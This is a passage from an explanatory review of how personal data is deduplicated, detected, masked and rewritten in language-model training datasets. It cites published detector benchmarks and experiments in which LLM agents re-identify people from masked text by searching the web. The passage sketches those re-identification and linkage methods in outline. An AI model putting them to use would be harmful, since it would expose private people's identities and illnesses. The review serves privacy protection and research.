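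That decision, which was not made with privacy in mind, could leave one copy of Marta's résumé for every snapshot that captured it. If 20 snapshots did, FineWeb would contain 20 copies. The attack on Wei and colleagues' largest model reached an AUC of 0.90 with 16 copies. FineWeb is about 40 times larger than that model's training set, which would dilute the copies and weaken the effect of repetition.

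Deduplication also misses copies when developers split a dataset to reduce the computation needed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open language models, describes removing identical documents from the whole dataset, running MinHash on the remaining 12.7 billion documents in 32 separate groups, and then searching for repeated passages in 56 groups. If documents were assigned to the 32 groups at random, two near-copies of Marta's résumé would have only a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same group, so MinHash would miss about 97% of such pairs. It would reduce a set of 1,000 near-copies to about 32, one per group. The process therefore works well on text with many near-copies but poorly on a page with only one or two. In C4, most sets of near-duplicates were pairs.

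Some repetition is useful. Kandpal and colleagues note that a model may need to memorise facts to answer questions without looking them up, and Lee and colleagues warn that cutting repeated passages could remove an author's credit but leave the text. *FineWeb2* reports that deduplication generally improved its models, though the gains varied between languages. Its curators also recorded how many copies each document had so they could test training more often on some of the heavily copied ones. Such repetition would undo part of the privacy benefit of deduplication. A curator concerned mainly with privacy could lower the substring threshold from 50 tokens to 20, which would catch more altered copies and some email signatures, but would also cut useful text and leave gaps in many documents.

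### The last copy

Deduplication is designed to keep one copy, so it barely reduces exposure. If someone's phone number appeared on 5,000 pages and now appears on one, anyone who searches the dataset can still find it. A detail that appeared only once, such as an account of an illness on a personal blog, remains in the dataset.

Models seldom reproduce text that appears only once in their training data, but such text can still affect them. Kandpal and colleagues collected passages that a model had both generated and seen once in training, and tested whether attacks could tell them from other text the model had generated. The AUC was close to 0.5, which is chance level, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack identified 10% of the once-seen passages, a hundred times as many as random guessing would. In the Hubble experiments, models trained on 100 billion tokens answered some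 test questions better after seeing a single copy of them in training. Much larger models would probably memorise more from one copy.

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record can change the output of a computation, so it directly addresses the risk from a single copy. Deduplication is still needed, because ten copies of Marta's résumé in ten records can together have a large effect even if each has a small one. Lee and colleagues consider deduplication insufficient for bank passwords and medical records, which they argue should never be in training data.

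## Detecting and masking personal details in text

A curator who has excluded some sites and removed duplicates still has billions of pages that mention people. Masking lets the curator keep those pages and remove only the personal details, by deleting each one or replacing it with a placeholder or an invented value. Suppose a company newsletter in the dataset contains this sentence:

"Marta Lind of Calder Sugar is back after chemotherapy; call her on 212-555-0147."

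A text might give a person's name, employer, illness and phone number. A program can find the phone number fairly easily, and the illness is the hardest to find.

### How detectors find a detail

The simplest detector is a regular expression. Elazar and colleagues searched for phone numbers with a pattern for a space followed by groups of three, three and four digits, with optional punctuation between the groups. It matches 212-555-0147 but not a number in the French layout, such as 01 99 00 12 34. It also matches ten-digit numbers that aren't phone numbers, so they discarded any match with "ISBN", "DOI" or "#" within 50 characters, since these often introduce the number of a book or paper.

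Some numbers contain a checksum, a digit that depends on the others. To check a payment card number, a program starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number is valid only if the total is a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes with a total of 30. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers would pass, so the check removes about 90% of random false alarms. It would also reject a real card number with a typing error or hidden digits. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, left checksums out of their detector partly for this reason, and partly because the rules differ between countries and change over time. Phone numbers have no checksum, so a detector has to judge them by their shape and the words around them.

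Names have no fixed format, so curators find them with a named-entity recogniser, a trained model that uses context to label words as people, places, organisations or dates. It could label "Marta Lind" as a person and "Calder Sugar" as an organisation. Microsoft's Presidio combines a recogniser with patterns and checksums. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on filtering personal data out of payments by AI agents, explains how Presidio scores each detection. A pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum, and the recogniser's detections score between 0 and 1. The user sets a minimum score. The scores are rules of thumb, not probabilities, so a minimum of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the detections are correct.

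Newer detectors are adapted language models. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the developers first trained a small model to generate text, then altered it to read the words on both sides of each token and label the token instead of predicting the next one. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, uses only 50 million for any one token, and can run on a laptop.

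Privacy Filter calculates the probabilities of 33 labels for each token. One label marks ordinary text. The other 32 cover eight categories of personal detail, each with separate labels for the beginning, middle and end of a detail and for a detail only one token long. If "Marta" and "Lind" are one token each, "Marta" should be labelled as the beginning of a private person's name and "Lind" as its end. A final step chooses the most probable consistent sequence of labels, so a name cannot end before it begins. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

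The eight categories are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None covers employers or illnesses, so even if Privacy Filter made no mistakes, it would leave "Calder Sugar" and "chemotherapy" in the sentence. To catch those as well, a curator can ask a general-purpose language model to judge each document, but this takes far more computation.

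### Four ways to handle a detected detail

Once a detector has found Marta's name and phone number, the curator has four main options.

| Action | What remains of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Drop the document | Nothing |
| Delete the details | of Calder Sugar is back after chemotherapy; call her on . |
| Insert placeholders | NAME of Calder Sugar is back after chemotherapy; call her on PHONE. |
| Insert invented values | Joan Mertz of Calder Sugar is back after chemotherapy; call her on 212-555-0183. |

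Dropping the document is the only action that also removes the illness and the employer. It also works with a much less sensitive detector, because finding one personal detail is enough to drop the document. If the newsletter contains five such details and the detector has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it will find all five only 33% of the time but at least one 99.97% of the time. However, a single false alarm would also remove the whole newsletter.

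Deleting the details keeps the rest of the newsletter but leaves broken sentences for the model to learn from. Placeholders keep the grammar intact and show what kind of detail was there. A curator can use one generic placeholder throughout, or give each person a code that stays the same across the dataset. The codes help a model follow who did what. However, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) points out that the codes also let an attacker connect everything the dataset contains about one person, which makes that person easier to identify.

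Invented values read most naturally, and they can hide the detector's mistakes. If placeholders replace all the detected phone numbers, any number still visible is one the detector missed and is probably real. A reader could not easily pick it out among invented numbers. But an invented number might belong to a stranger, and the curator has to use the same invented name for Marta throughout a document or the text stops making sense. Presidio can replace details with codes or counters, but not with consistent invented values of the same type, according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), which tests small language models for generating such values.

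### What curators mask in practice

Several teams have published what they mask. The table draws on *The FineWeb Datasets*; the Apertus report by Hernández-Cano and colleagues; *Dolma* (2024), which describes the dataset behind early OLMo models; *Olmo 3*; and *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), a report on a model for writing code.

| Dataset | What the curators look for | What they do with it |
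|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Email addresses, public IP addresses | Anonymise the detail |
| Apertus, web text | Email addresses, IP addresses, IBAN bank account numbers | Insert a placeholder |
| Dolma | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Insert placeholders, or drop documents with six or more |
| Olmo 3, PDF files | Government IDs, logins, and sensitive facts about a specific person | Drop the document |
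| SantaCoder | Email addresses, IP addresses, access keys | Replace email and IP addresses with invented values |

The FineWeb and Apertus filters would leave Marta's sentence unchanged because it contains no email address, IP address or IBAN. Dolma's filter would replace her phone number and leave the rest. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model trained partly on FineWeb-2, notes that names and phone numbers may remain in that dataset, whose curators offer a form for requesting removal.

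Dolma's curators drop documents with six or more matches because pages full of phone numbers and email addresses are more likely to contain other personal data. They report that 0.02% of their Common Crawl documents had one to five matches and 0.001% had more. These shares are surprisingly low, given that Elazar and colleagues estimated that C4, with about 365 million documents, contains 19.7 million phone numbers, or roughly one for every 19 documents. Many of those numbers appear together on the same pages, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so Dolma's filter may have missed many phone numbers.

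Only the Olmo 3 filter would target the illness. Its curators collected 160 million PDF files and used a language model, Gemma 3 12B, to check the first page of each for sensitive details such as government IDs, and for medical, employment, educational, location or biographical information linked to a specific person. Taken literally, the second test would exclude most scientific papers, because they name their authors' employers. The team therefore used the results to write rules for which types of document to remove or keep. If Marta's newsletter were a PDF with the sentence on page one, the model should flag it. If the sentence were on page two, the file would get through unless the model flagged something else on page one.

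The other four filters leave names in place, although names made up more than 96% of Presidio's detections in C4 and the Pile. One reason is that detecting names takes more computation. A pattern search runs quickly on ordinary processors, whereas a recogniser has to run a neural network over trillions of words. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe their patterns as a best-effort approach for hundreds of terabytes of text. Hsu and Berlin built a detector with only 141 million parameters that runs two to ten times as fast as the larger ones they compared it with, but its 12 categories do not include names. Another reason for leaving names in place is that a model needs many of them, such as those of authors and politicians, to be useful.

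Leaving phone numbers in place is harder to justify, because pattern matching can find them. But their formats differ between countries, and Apertus covers more than 1,800 languages. Even in English web text, a third of the matches Elazar and colleagues checked in one dataset were not phone numbers.

#### Code

A pattern-based filter can easily damage code. For example, a software version such as 2.4.1.3 has the same form as an IP address. Ben Allal and colleagues therefore ignored addresses made of four single digits unless "dns" or "server" appeared within 100 characters. They also left private network addresses alone, since these do not identify a machine on the public internet.

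To find access keys, they used a tool that flags random-looking strings, then filtered out readable text such as file paths. They also filtered out hashes, which look just like keys but are used to check files. If more than 2% of a file's lines mentioned "hash" or "sha", they left all its keys in place to avoid breaking the file. They postponed work on names, usernames and passwords. Apertus doesn't mask code or mathematics at all, because pattern matching produces too many false alarms there, so any email addresses still in its code datasets stay in the training data.

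### How well detectors score

The SantaCoder team published an early test of this kind of filter. They started with 4,000 code files and used patterns and a key-finding tool to select 400 likely to contain personal data. Twelve volunteers labelled the files, one person per file, and another member reviewed the labels. The team then ran their detection tools on the files and corrected any labelling errors this revealed.

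The files contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and 34 keys. Precision and recall were both above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80%, but recall was only slightly above 50%. With so few keys, the true recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

The way the test files were selected probably made the filter's results look better than they should. A file whose only email address had an unusual format would not have matched the patterns, so it was unlikely to be among the 400, and the missed address would not have been counted if the file was left out. The test files also contained much more personal data than ordinary code. In the full dataset, the filter flagged something in 8% of Python files, 6% of Java files and 4% of JavaScript files, so its precision is probably lower on the full dataset than in the test.

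Later work by the same collaboration supports this suspicion. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on its next code model, describes a trained detector and a much larger set of labelled examples, including 6,463 email addresses. The detector's biggest improvement over the older tools was in finding keys. The older key-finding tool had produced many false alarms in programming languages such as Go and C#, which the earlier test had hardly covered.

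#### Privacy Filter

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a set of artificial texts in six languages, and measured 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall, counted by token. Reviewers found that many of the apparent false alarms were real details that the dataset's creators had not labelled. A larger model, GPT-5.4, attributed about 10,000 of the false alarms to missing labels, and people who checked 100 of those cases agreed every time. Excluding the 10,000 cases raised precision to 96.8%. OpenAI also tried using a model to review the details that Privacy Filter had missed, but the model agreed with people only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. The correction could therefore raise precision but do little to lower recall.

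*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) is an independent test of the detector on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The table gives F1 scores for some of the English tests. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. GLiNER is a small model that looks for whatever categories the user names, and GPT-4o is an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Test texts | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
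|---|---|---|---|---|
| General artificial texts (AI4Privacy) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Customer support | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Financial documents | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Medical questions | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Legal questions | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Privacy Filter did far better than Presidio on every set, but its score nearly halved between the general texts and the medical questions. Most of that drop came from precision, which fell to 32%, while recall was still 82%. The medical and legal sets label only details about the person asking the question, so a correctly detected doctor's name counts as a false alarm. When OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of the training examples from these sets, its F1 score by token rose from 0.55 to 0.96, so much of the gap came from the filter and the datasets using different rules for what to mask. In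 the financial documents the problem was low recall, at 49%. The filter found account numbers but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits.

Scores also vary by type of detail. In the customer-support texts, Privacy Filter's F1 score was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. A curator using it on Marta's newsletter could expect it to detect the phone number much more reliably than the name.

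#### Presidio

Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio on the invented details in their medical conversations. They counted a detail as found if Presidio masked it, even under the wrong category.

| Detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Name | 69% | 100% |
| Location | 56% | 62% |
| Date | 13% | 100% |

Presidio found every date by masking almost anything that resembled one, including quantities of medicine. It missed 38% of locations. The result for phone numbers was near-perfect partly because every number in the test data had the same American format.

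#### Disagreement over labels

A detector's score depends partly on how the test set is labeled. Hsu and Berlin used GPT-5 Mini to relabel two widely used test sets according to detailed written definitions. In one of them, AI4Privacy, between 59% and 86% of the original labels in five categories, including passport and social security numbers, were not kept. For example, the original labels treat the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Under the new labels, a detector that ignores the code is no longer marked wrong.

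The new labels may also be wrong. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disagreements in AI4Privacy and agreed with the new labels only 68% and 72% of the time. A difference of a few points between detectors on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Hsu and Berlin also compared the detectors' recall after adjusting each one so that it rarely raised false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. This is closer to a curator's situation than a test on texts packed with personal data. Their own small detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons using their labels and in 9 of 14 using the original labels.

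### Why scores fall on real web pages

Test sentences often introduce a phone number with a phrase such as "my phone number is", but web pages often list the number alone, in a footer or a table column. OpenAI used short artificial examples to test how much such clues matter. Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers when a clue came just before the number, 57% when it came after, and 32% when there was none. The words "call her on" therefore make Marta's number fairly easy to detect, but the filter could easily miss the same number in a staff list. Clues matter much less for names, and the filter found 89% of them without any.

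People also disguise their contact details to keep crawlers from collecting them, for example by writing an email address with "at" and "dot" or replacing digits with words. A simple pattern would miss both. Privacy Filter found 98% of the disguised email addresses but only 67% of the details with digits replaced by words.

#### Other languages

Recall also falls in languages that are rare in a detector's training data. On one set of artificial examples from OpenAI, each with a clue before the personal detail, recall was 96% in English, 79% in Russian and Mandarin Chinese, and 72% in Turkish.

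Uppala reports much worse results for some scripts, with F1 scores of 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Farsi. The test used names in encyclopaedia-style text, where Privacy Filter scored only 0.40 even in English. Many people named in such text are public figures, whom the filter should leave unmasked, so the scores exaggerate how often it would miss a private person. The gap between English and the other languages is still a reason for caution when cleaning a multilingual dataset. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* reports a small test of the same filter in which non-English addresses were the largest source of missed details.

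#### Whose names detectors miss

A recogniser learns what names look like from its training examples. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, and that it is more likely to miss names underrepresented in its training data. The filter would then protect people from some communities less than others. Overall recall can be high despite this gap. If 95% of the names in a test follow common English patterns, and the detector finds 99% of those but only 60% of the rest, its overall recall is still 97%. OpenAI's model card breaks results down by language and type of detail, but not by the origin of the name.

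### Whether masking reduces leakage

After masking, the remaining risk comes mainly from copies the detector missed. If Marta's number appears in 16 documents and the detector has an independent 95% chance of finding it in each, there is a 56% chance that at least one copy remains. If any remain, there are usually only one or two. In the Hubble experiments, text with 16 copies was far easier to detect in a model than text with one, so even imperfect masking could greatly reduce memorisation. But misses are rarely independent. If the number is in the same bare footer on all 16 pages, the detector will probably find every copy or none.

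In an early study of masking and leakage, Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They compared masking and differential privacy with ordinary training, and concluded that masking reduces leakage but does not prevent it, because recognisers miss some details. Models trained with differential privacy still leaked about 3% of the personal details. On the court cases, masking harmed the models' text prediction about as much as differential privacy did.

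The researchers had no hand-made list of the personal data in these datasets, so they relied on recognisers to identify it. Any detail that a recogniser misses is therefore likely to be left unmasked and to go undetected in the leakage test.

Newer experiments show that the effect of masking depends heavily on which categories of detail the filter covers. When Zhao and colleagues masked patient records with Privacy Filter before fine-tuning, the models still learned the planted drug names about as well as without masking, because medicines are not among the filter's categories. For the same reason, the filter would leave "chemotherapy" unmasked in Marta's sentence.

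Masking can help an attacker if a developer publishes the masked dataset but trains on the original, because the attacker can use the masked text to prompt the model for the missing details. Furukawa and Oprea tested this on a model fine-tuned on unmasked medical conversations. With the masked record and 50 guesses, an attacker recovered 22.6% of the home cities from the fine-tuned model, compared with 8.0% from the same model before fine-tuning.

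All these experiments used fine-tuning. No published experiment seems to have pretrained two matching models on web text, one with masking and one without, and compared how much personal data they leak. Apertus does not provide this comparison because its developers did not train an unmasked counterpart. The claim that masking reduces leakage from foundation models therefore rests on experiments with small models and fine-tuning, and on the reasonable assumption that a model cannot repeat details that were not in its training data.

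### What masking costs

Masking every name would remove facts that people expect a model to know. "Marie Curie discovered radium" would become "NAME discovered radium". OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant to avoid this by masking only the names of private people, but an accountant and a government minister can share a name, and a sentence may not show which person it refers to. OpenAI reports that the filter sometimes masks public figures and organisations by mistake. The company has also trained an internal version that distinguishes private information, such as a home address, from public information, such as the address of an official state residence.

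Masking tools also damage text that they mistake for personal details. If Presidio were used to clean a medical model's training data, it would replace many doses with date placeholders. In code, replacing a hash or a version number can break the program. The choice of replacement values also matters, because a random IP address could belong to a real machine. SantaCoder's curators replaced IP addresses with one of five random ones. For StarCoder, the team switched to five private addresses that do not lead anywhere on the public internet.

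Models trained on masked text also learn to write placeholders. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on conversations masked with Presidio, then gave them tasks that required personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor with the user's date of birth. Only 64.3% of the medical answers and 84.8% of the legal ones were free of placeholders, compared with 100% for models trained on unmasked text. Standard measures of text quality barely changed, so a developer relying on them alone would miss the problem. The effect is probably weaker in web-scale training, where placeholders make up a much smaller share of the text.

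## Re-identifying people from masked text

Even if a detector found every name, the rest of the text could still identify someone. Suppose Marta Lind posts this on a support forum, and a curator masks her name:

"NAME here. I'm 42 and an accountant in Calder. I finished chemotherapy in March and swam across the reservoir in June."

Each detail reduces the number of people who could have written the post.

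| Detail | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in Calder | 6,000 |
| Is an accountant | 20 |
| Is 42 | 2 |
| Swam across the reservoir in June | 1 |

Forty people joined the swim, but only one is a 42-year-old accountant. If the local newspaper printed the swimmers' names, a stranger could compare that list with a staff page and connect Marta to the post. The stranger would then learn about her illness, which the newspaper never mentioned.

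Some combinations of personal details identify people more easily than others. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old female chief executive, who is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one because fewer people fit the description. Gender, date of birth and postcode together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population, according to research cited in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2022).

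### Two ways to score masked text

The Text Anonymization Benchmark contains 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Twelve law students annotated them, according to *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024). The students marked the passages that a curator would have to mask to conceal a particular person's identity, and labelled each as a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier. A masking tool's score is the share of these identifiers that it hides. The tool gets credit for a name only if it masks every occurrence, because a single unmasked occurrence reveals the others.

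This score measures agreement with annotators, who had to judge which details an outsider could use to identify someone. It also gives the same weight to a nationality shared by millions of people as to a job title held by only one. A tool can therefore score well by masking many harmless details while missing the one that identifies the person.

The alternative is to simulate an attacker. Researchers give the masked text to a language model, ask it who the person is or what it can infer about them, and compare the answer with the truth. They must also decide what else the attacker can consult. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) compares an attacker who has court summaries and legal reports with one who has the original judgments. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) reports that the amount of background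 knowledge notably affects the attacker's accuracy.

Researchers also have to define success, which could mean naming the person, guessing the masked words or inferring a fact such as the person's age. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a model to infer 15 kinds of personal detail about everyone mentioned in 144 of the court judgments. It defines protection as the share of details that the model can no longer infer, so if the model still gets 8 out of 10, protection is 20%. Protection was as low as 33% even when a tool had masked more than 90% of the annotated passages. The model could then still infer two-thirds of the details, but those details don't necessarily identify a person. For example, inferring that an applicant is a Polish man counts as two failures, though millions of people fit that description.

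Misleading text can also score as private. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, edited medical case descriptions by replacing clues to the patient's sex with the opposite ones, such as "he" for "she". The swaps misled the attacking model in 74% of cases, and a score based on the model's confidence in the right answer rated the swapped text the most private of eight versions. When the researchers told the model about the swap, its average confidence in the right answer rose from 25% to 77%, which showed that the text still contained information about the patient's sex.

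### Inferring personal attributes

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) examined what models can infer from text they have never seen. They gave models posts by Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, occupation and income. The models could infer many of these, and masking did not effectively prevent it. Attribute inference can harm a person even if nobody learns their name. Pilán and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every case involving one nationality ends in the same verdict. Anyone who knows that a person of that nationality is in the dataset then knows that person's verdict.

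The same group then used this ability to improve masking. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), one model guesses a person's attributes from the text, another rewrites the clues behind the guesses, and the two steps repeat. In tests with 13 models, this method protected privacy better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful. According to Oh and colleagues, the paper also reports that a model could still infer 66.3% of attributes after ordinary masking with a named-entity recogniser.

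Krčo and colleagues tested the method independently. They built profiles of invented people from US census data, choosing profiles that were almost certainly unique on five details, such as birth date, state and occupation. A model then wrote a text about each person. The attacker succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than about five people. The table shows how often it succeeded.

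| Masking method | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general masking prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting, with the exact list of details to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting, with Presidio's list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

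Repeated rewriting worked extremely well when the researchers told the model exactly which kinds of detail to hide. When they gave it Presidio's general list instead, it did no better than Presidio itself. A curator cleaning web pages cannot list every revealing detail in advance, so the result with the general list, shown in the last row, is probably closer to real use. The method also focuses on one person per document, which Oh and colleagues found can leave other people in the text less protected.

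### Putting names to masked text

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model with web search could find real people, which the attacker in RAT-Bench never has to do. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The search model then named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

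Other tests drew on 1,250 real interviews about how people use AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025 with identifying details removed. The attack in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) identified 6 of 24 scientists by matching their descriptions of research projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 scientists and judged that they had identified 9. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li examined all 1,250 and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. The true identities are not public, so some of these matches may be wrong.

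To test this with known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. They removed personal names and revealing titles, and hid the original Reddit posts from the attacking models' search results. The best five of 15 model set-ups each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. When a model reported high confidence, its answer was usually right. For six set-ups, counting only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%, so an attacker could automatically discard most of the wrong names.

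Wen and Li then used Presidio to mask a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects at least one set-up had already identified. Average accuracy across 12 set-ups fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still identified the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the revealing material was ordinary wording, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy to 34.2%. Some models detected the resulting contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

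Failed attacks can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model did not choose it, the model named a wrong person 81.6% of the time. If the interview described an illness or a crime, the wrongly named person could face the consequences.

### Whether the tests favour the attacker

*The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) argues that published attacks exaggerate the risk. In one attack, a model named people in 5 of 7 masked Swiss court rulings, but the researchers had chosen cases they could already link to news reports and gave the model those reports. In another, a model recognised 59% of celebrities from masked biographies. Ochs and Habernal showed that a chatbot could name a film star from just a few keywords, so the result is weak evidence that a model could identify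 someone who isn't famous, like Marta.

Ochs and Habernal's third example is the attack by Lukas and colleagues. The attacking model had trained on the original documents before it tried to fill in the masked names, and Ochs and Habernal attribute the attack's success to memorisation. When the models trained on masked documents instead, they reconstructed none of the masked details.

Ochs and Habernal then tested the attack on obscure texts. They collected 41 transcripts of travel videos with fewer than 100 views each, all posted after the attacking model was released, and 28 Czech court notices that were unlikely to be in its training data. They masked the texts and gave the model three guesses for each gap. It recovered 19% of the masked details in the videos and 5.5% in the court notices.

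Many of the correct guesses were places. One transcript mentioned an "I Love NY" gift shop, which revealed the masked city. The model guessed fewer than 1% of the personal names in the court notices, and only because Presidio had masked a name in some places but missed it in another. In the videos, most of the correct names belonged to public or religious figures, and the model failed to name the people who made the videos.

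This is good evidence that models cannot guess an unknown person's name, but it doesn't show that masked text is anonymous. The model had no web search, and a stranger would identify Marta by searching for the swim rather than by guessing what "NAME" stood for. Ochs and Habernal accept that masking gives no guarantee. They argue that only tests on private documents could establish how well masking works, and report that their university's ethics board rejected a plan to use leaked documents.

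Several results still hold despite the objection, though in a narrower form. The 43 matches in Anthropic's interviews involve real participants, text masked by the publisher and information that anyone can find online. The 3.4% rate is probably a better guide to ordinary masked text than the 67% for Hacker News users, who had chosen to link their accounts to their names. But the participants whom researchers matched had public work that a search could find, and many people have none.

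The AgentDoxx result holds only in part. Three models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without search, so they already had information about them from training. The models needed search to identify others. Kimi K3, one of the strongest models, first found the right name in its search results for 19.1% of the interviews. When Wen and Li repeated those cases without search, it got only a quarter of them right. Everyone in the test had a public web page, and Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as estimates for the whole population.

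RAT-Bench uses invented people, so fame can't skew its results. However, its estimates measure how few people share a set of details. To identify someone, a real attacker would still need a source that lists those details alongside names.

Ochs and Habernal also argue that masking cannot protect information that is already public. The argument is convincing for the Swiss rulings, because newspapers had reported the cases, but weaker when the masked text adds something that isn't public, such as Marta's chemotherapy.

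Masked text is therefore unsafe to treat as anonymous if its details also appear elsewhere under the person's name. Nobody has established how much masked text this applies to. The GDPR's test is whether a means of identifying someone is "reasonably likely" to be used, and a search that costs a few dollars is hard to rule out.

### One person in many documents

A web-scale dataset could contain Marta's forum post, the list of swimmers, her employer's staff page and her résumé. Most curators of such datasets leave names in place, so the same dataset might include both a masked post and the pages that identify its author. A curator who checks each document separately could find nothing wrong with any of them.

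The more someone writes, the easier it is to link their texts. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles per user and tried to match them using only the films and opinions mentioned. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Attacks that link a person's records across documents rarely work for people who appear only once. In *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), such an attack on hospital discharge letters succeeded for only 2.73% of people, even before any masking, because more than half of them appeared in a single letter and the letters used similar wording. Missed names made linking easier in the Enron emails, where the attack succeeded five times as often when the detectors' recall for people fell from 99% to 83%.

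Attackers face another difficulty at web scale, because many masked texts have no counterpart that names the author. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match to find. R is the chance that the attacker picks the right match for one of these people, W is the chance that the attacker picks a wrong one, and F is the chance that the attacker picks a match for someone who has none. Suppose R is 50%, W is 2% and F is 1%. Precision is 96% if everyone has a match, but falls to 33% if only one person in 100 does.

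Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attacker could find 9% of true matches at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require at most about one false match per million people without a true match, but their test included only 5,000 such people. Even if none of those 5,000 were falsely matched, the actual false-match rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models can link many accounts within a limited group, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably across the whole web.

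An attacker who has the original text can recover the masked details by matching the unmasked phrases to it. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) assumes such an attacker as a worst case and notes that the matching takes little technical skill. This assumption may be unrealistic for hospital records, but it is reasonable for scraped pages. These are often still online or in Common Crawl's archive, and masking a dataset cannot make it anonymous while anyone can look up the originals.

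Someone who has access only to a model trained on the masked dataset is less able to re-identify people than someone who has the dataset. Lukas and colleagues' models failed to restore details after training on masked documents, which suggests that masking can keep names out of a model even when the dataset is not anonymous. But the model could learn that an accountant in Calder had chemotherapy before swimming across the reservoir, and reveal this to a user who already knows that Marta was the accountant in the race.

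## Rewriting records and generating synthetic substitutes

Masking changes only a few words of a text, so an illness or a reservoir swim can still identify Marta. A curator can instead have a language model rewrite each record in full. Marta's forum post might become one by a 45-year-old bookkeeper in another town who finished treatment in spring and ran a half-marathon in summer. The curator can also train a generator on thousands of forum posts and have it write new ones that don't correspond to any particular original.

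Rewriting preserves most of a dataset's variety, but each substitute is based on one person's record, so any personal detail left in the text is still about that person. A generator combines what it learned from everyone's records, and its developers can set a mathematical limit on how much any one record affects the output.

### What a rewriter keeps

Zhao and colleagues tried two instructions for rewriting invented medical records, each of which had a made-up drug name as its secret. The plain instruction asked a model to paraphrase the record and preserve every medical fact. The privacy-aware instruction asked it to replace anything rare or distinctive enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional value, and to leave common clinical information alone. Their example record came out like this:

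| | Original | Plain rewriting | Privacy-aware rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Royce851 Keeling91 | Royce851 Keeling91 | Avery Morgan |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1986 | 14 March 1986 | 22 June 1985 |
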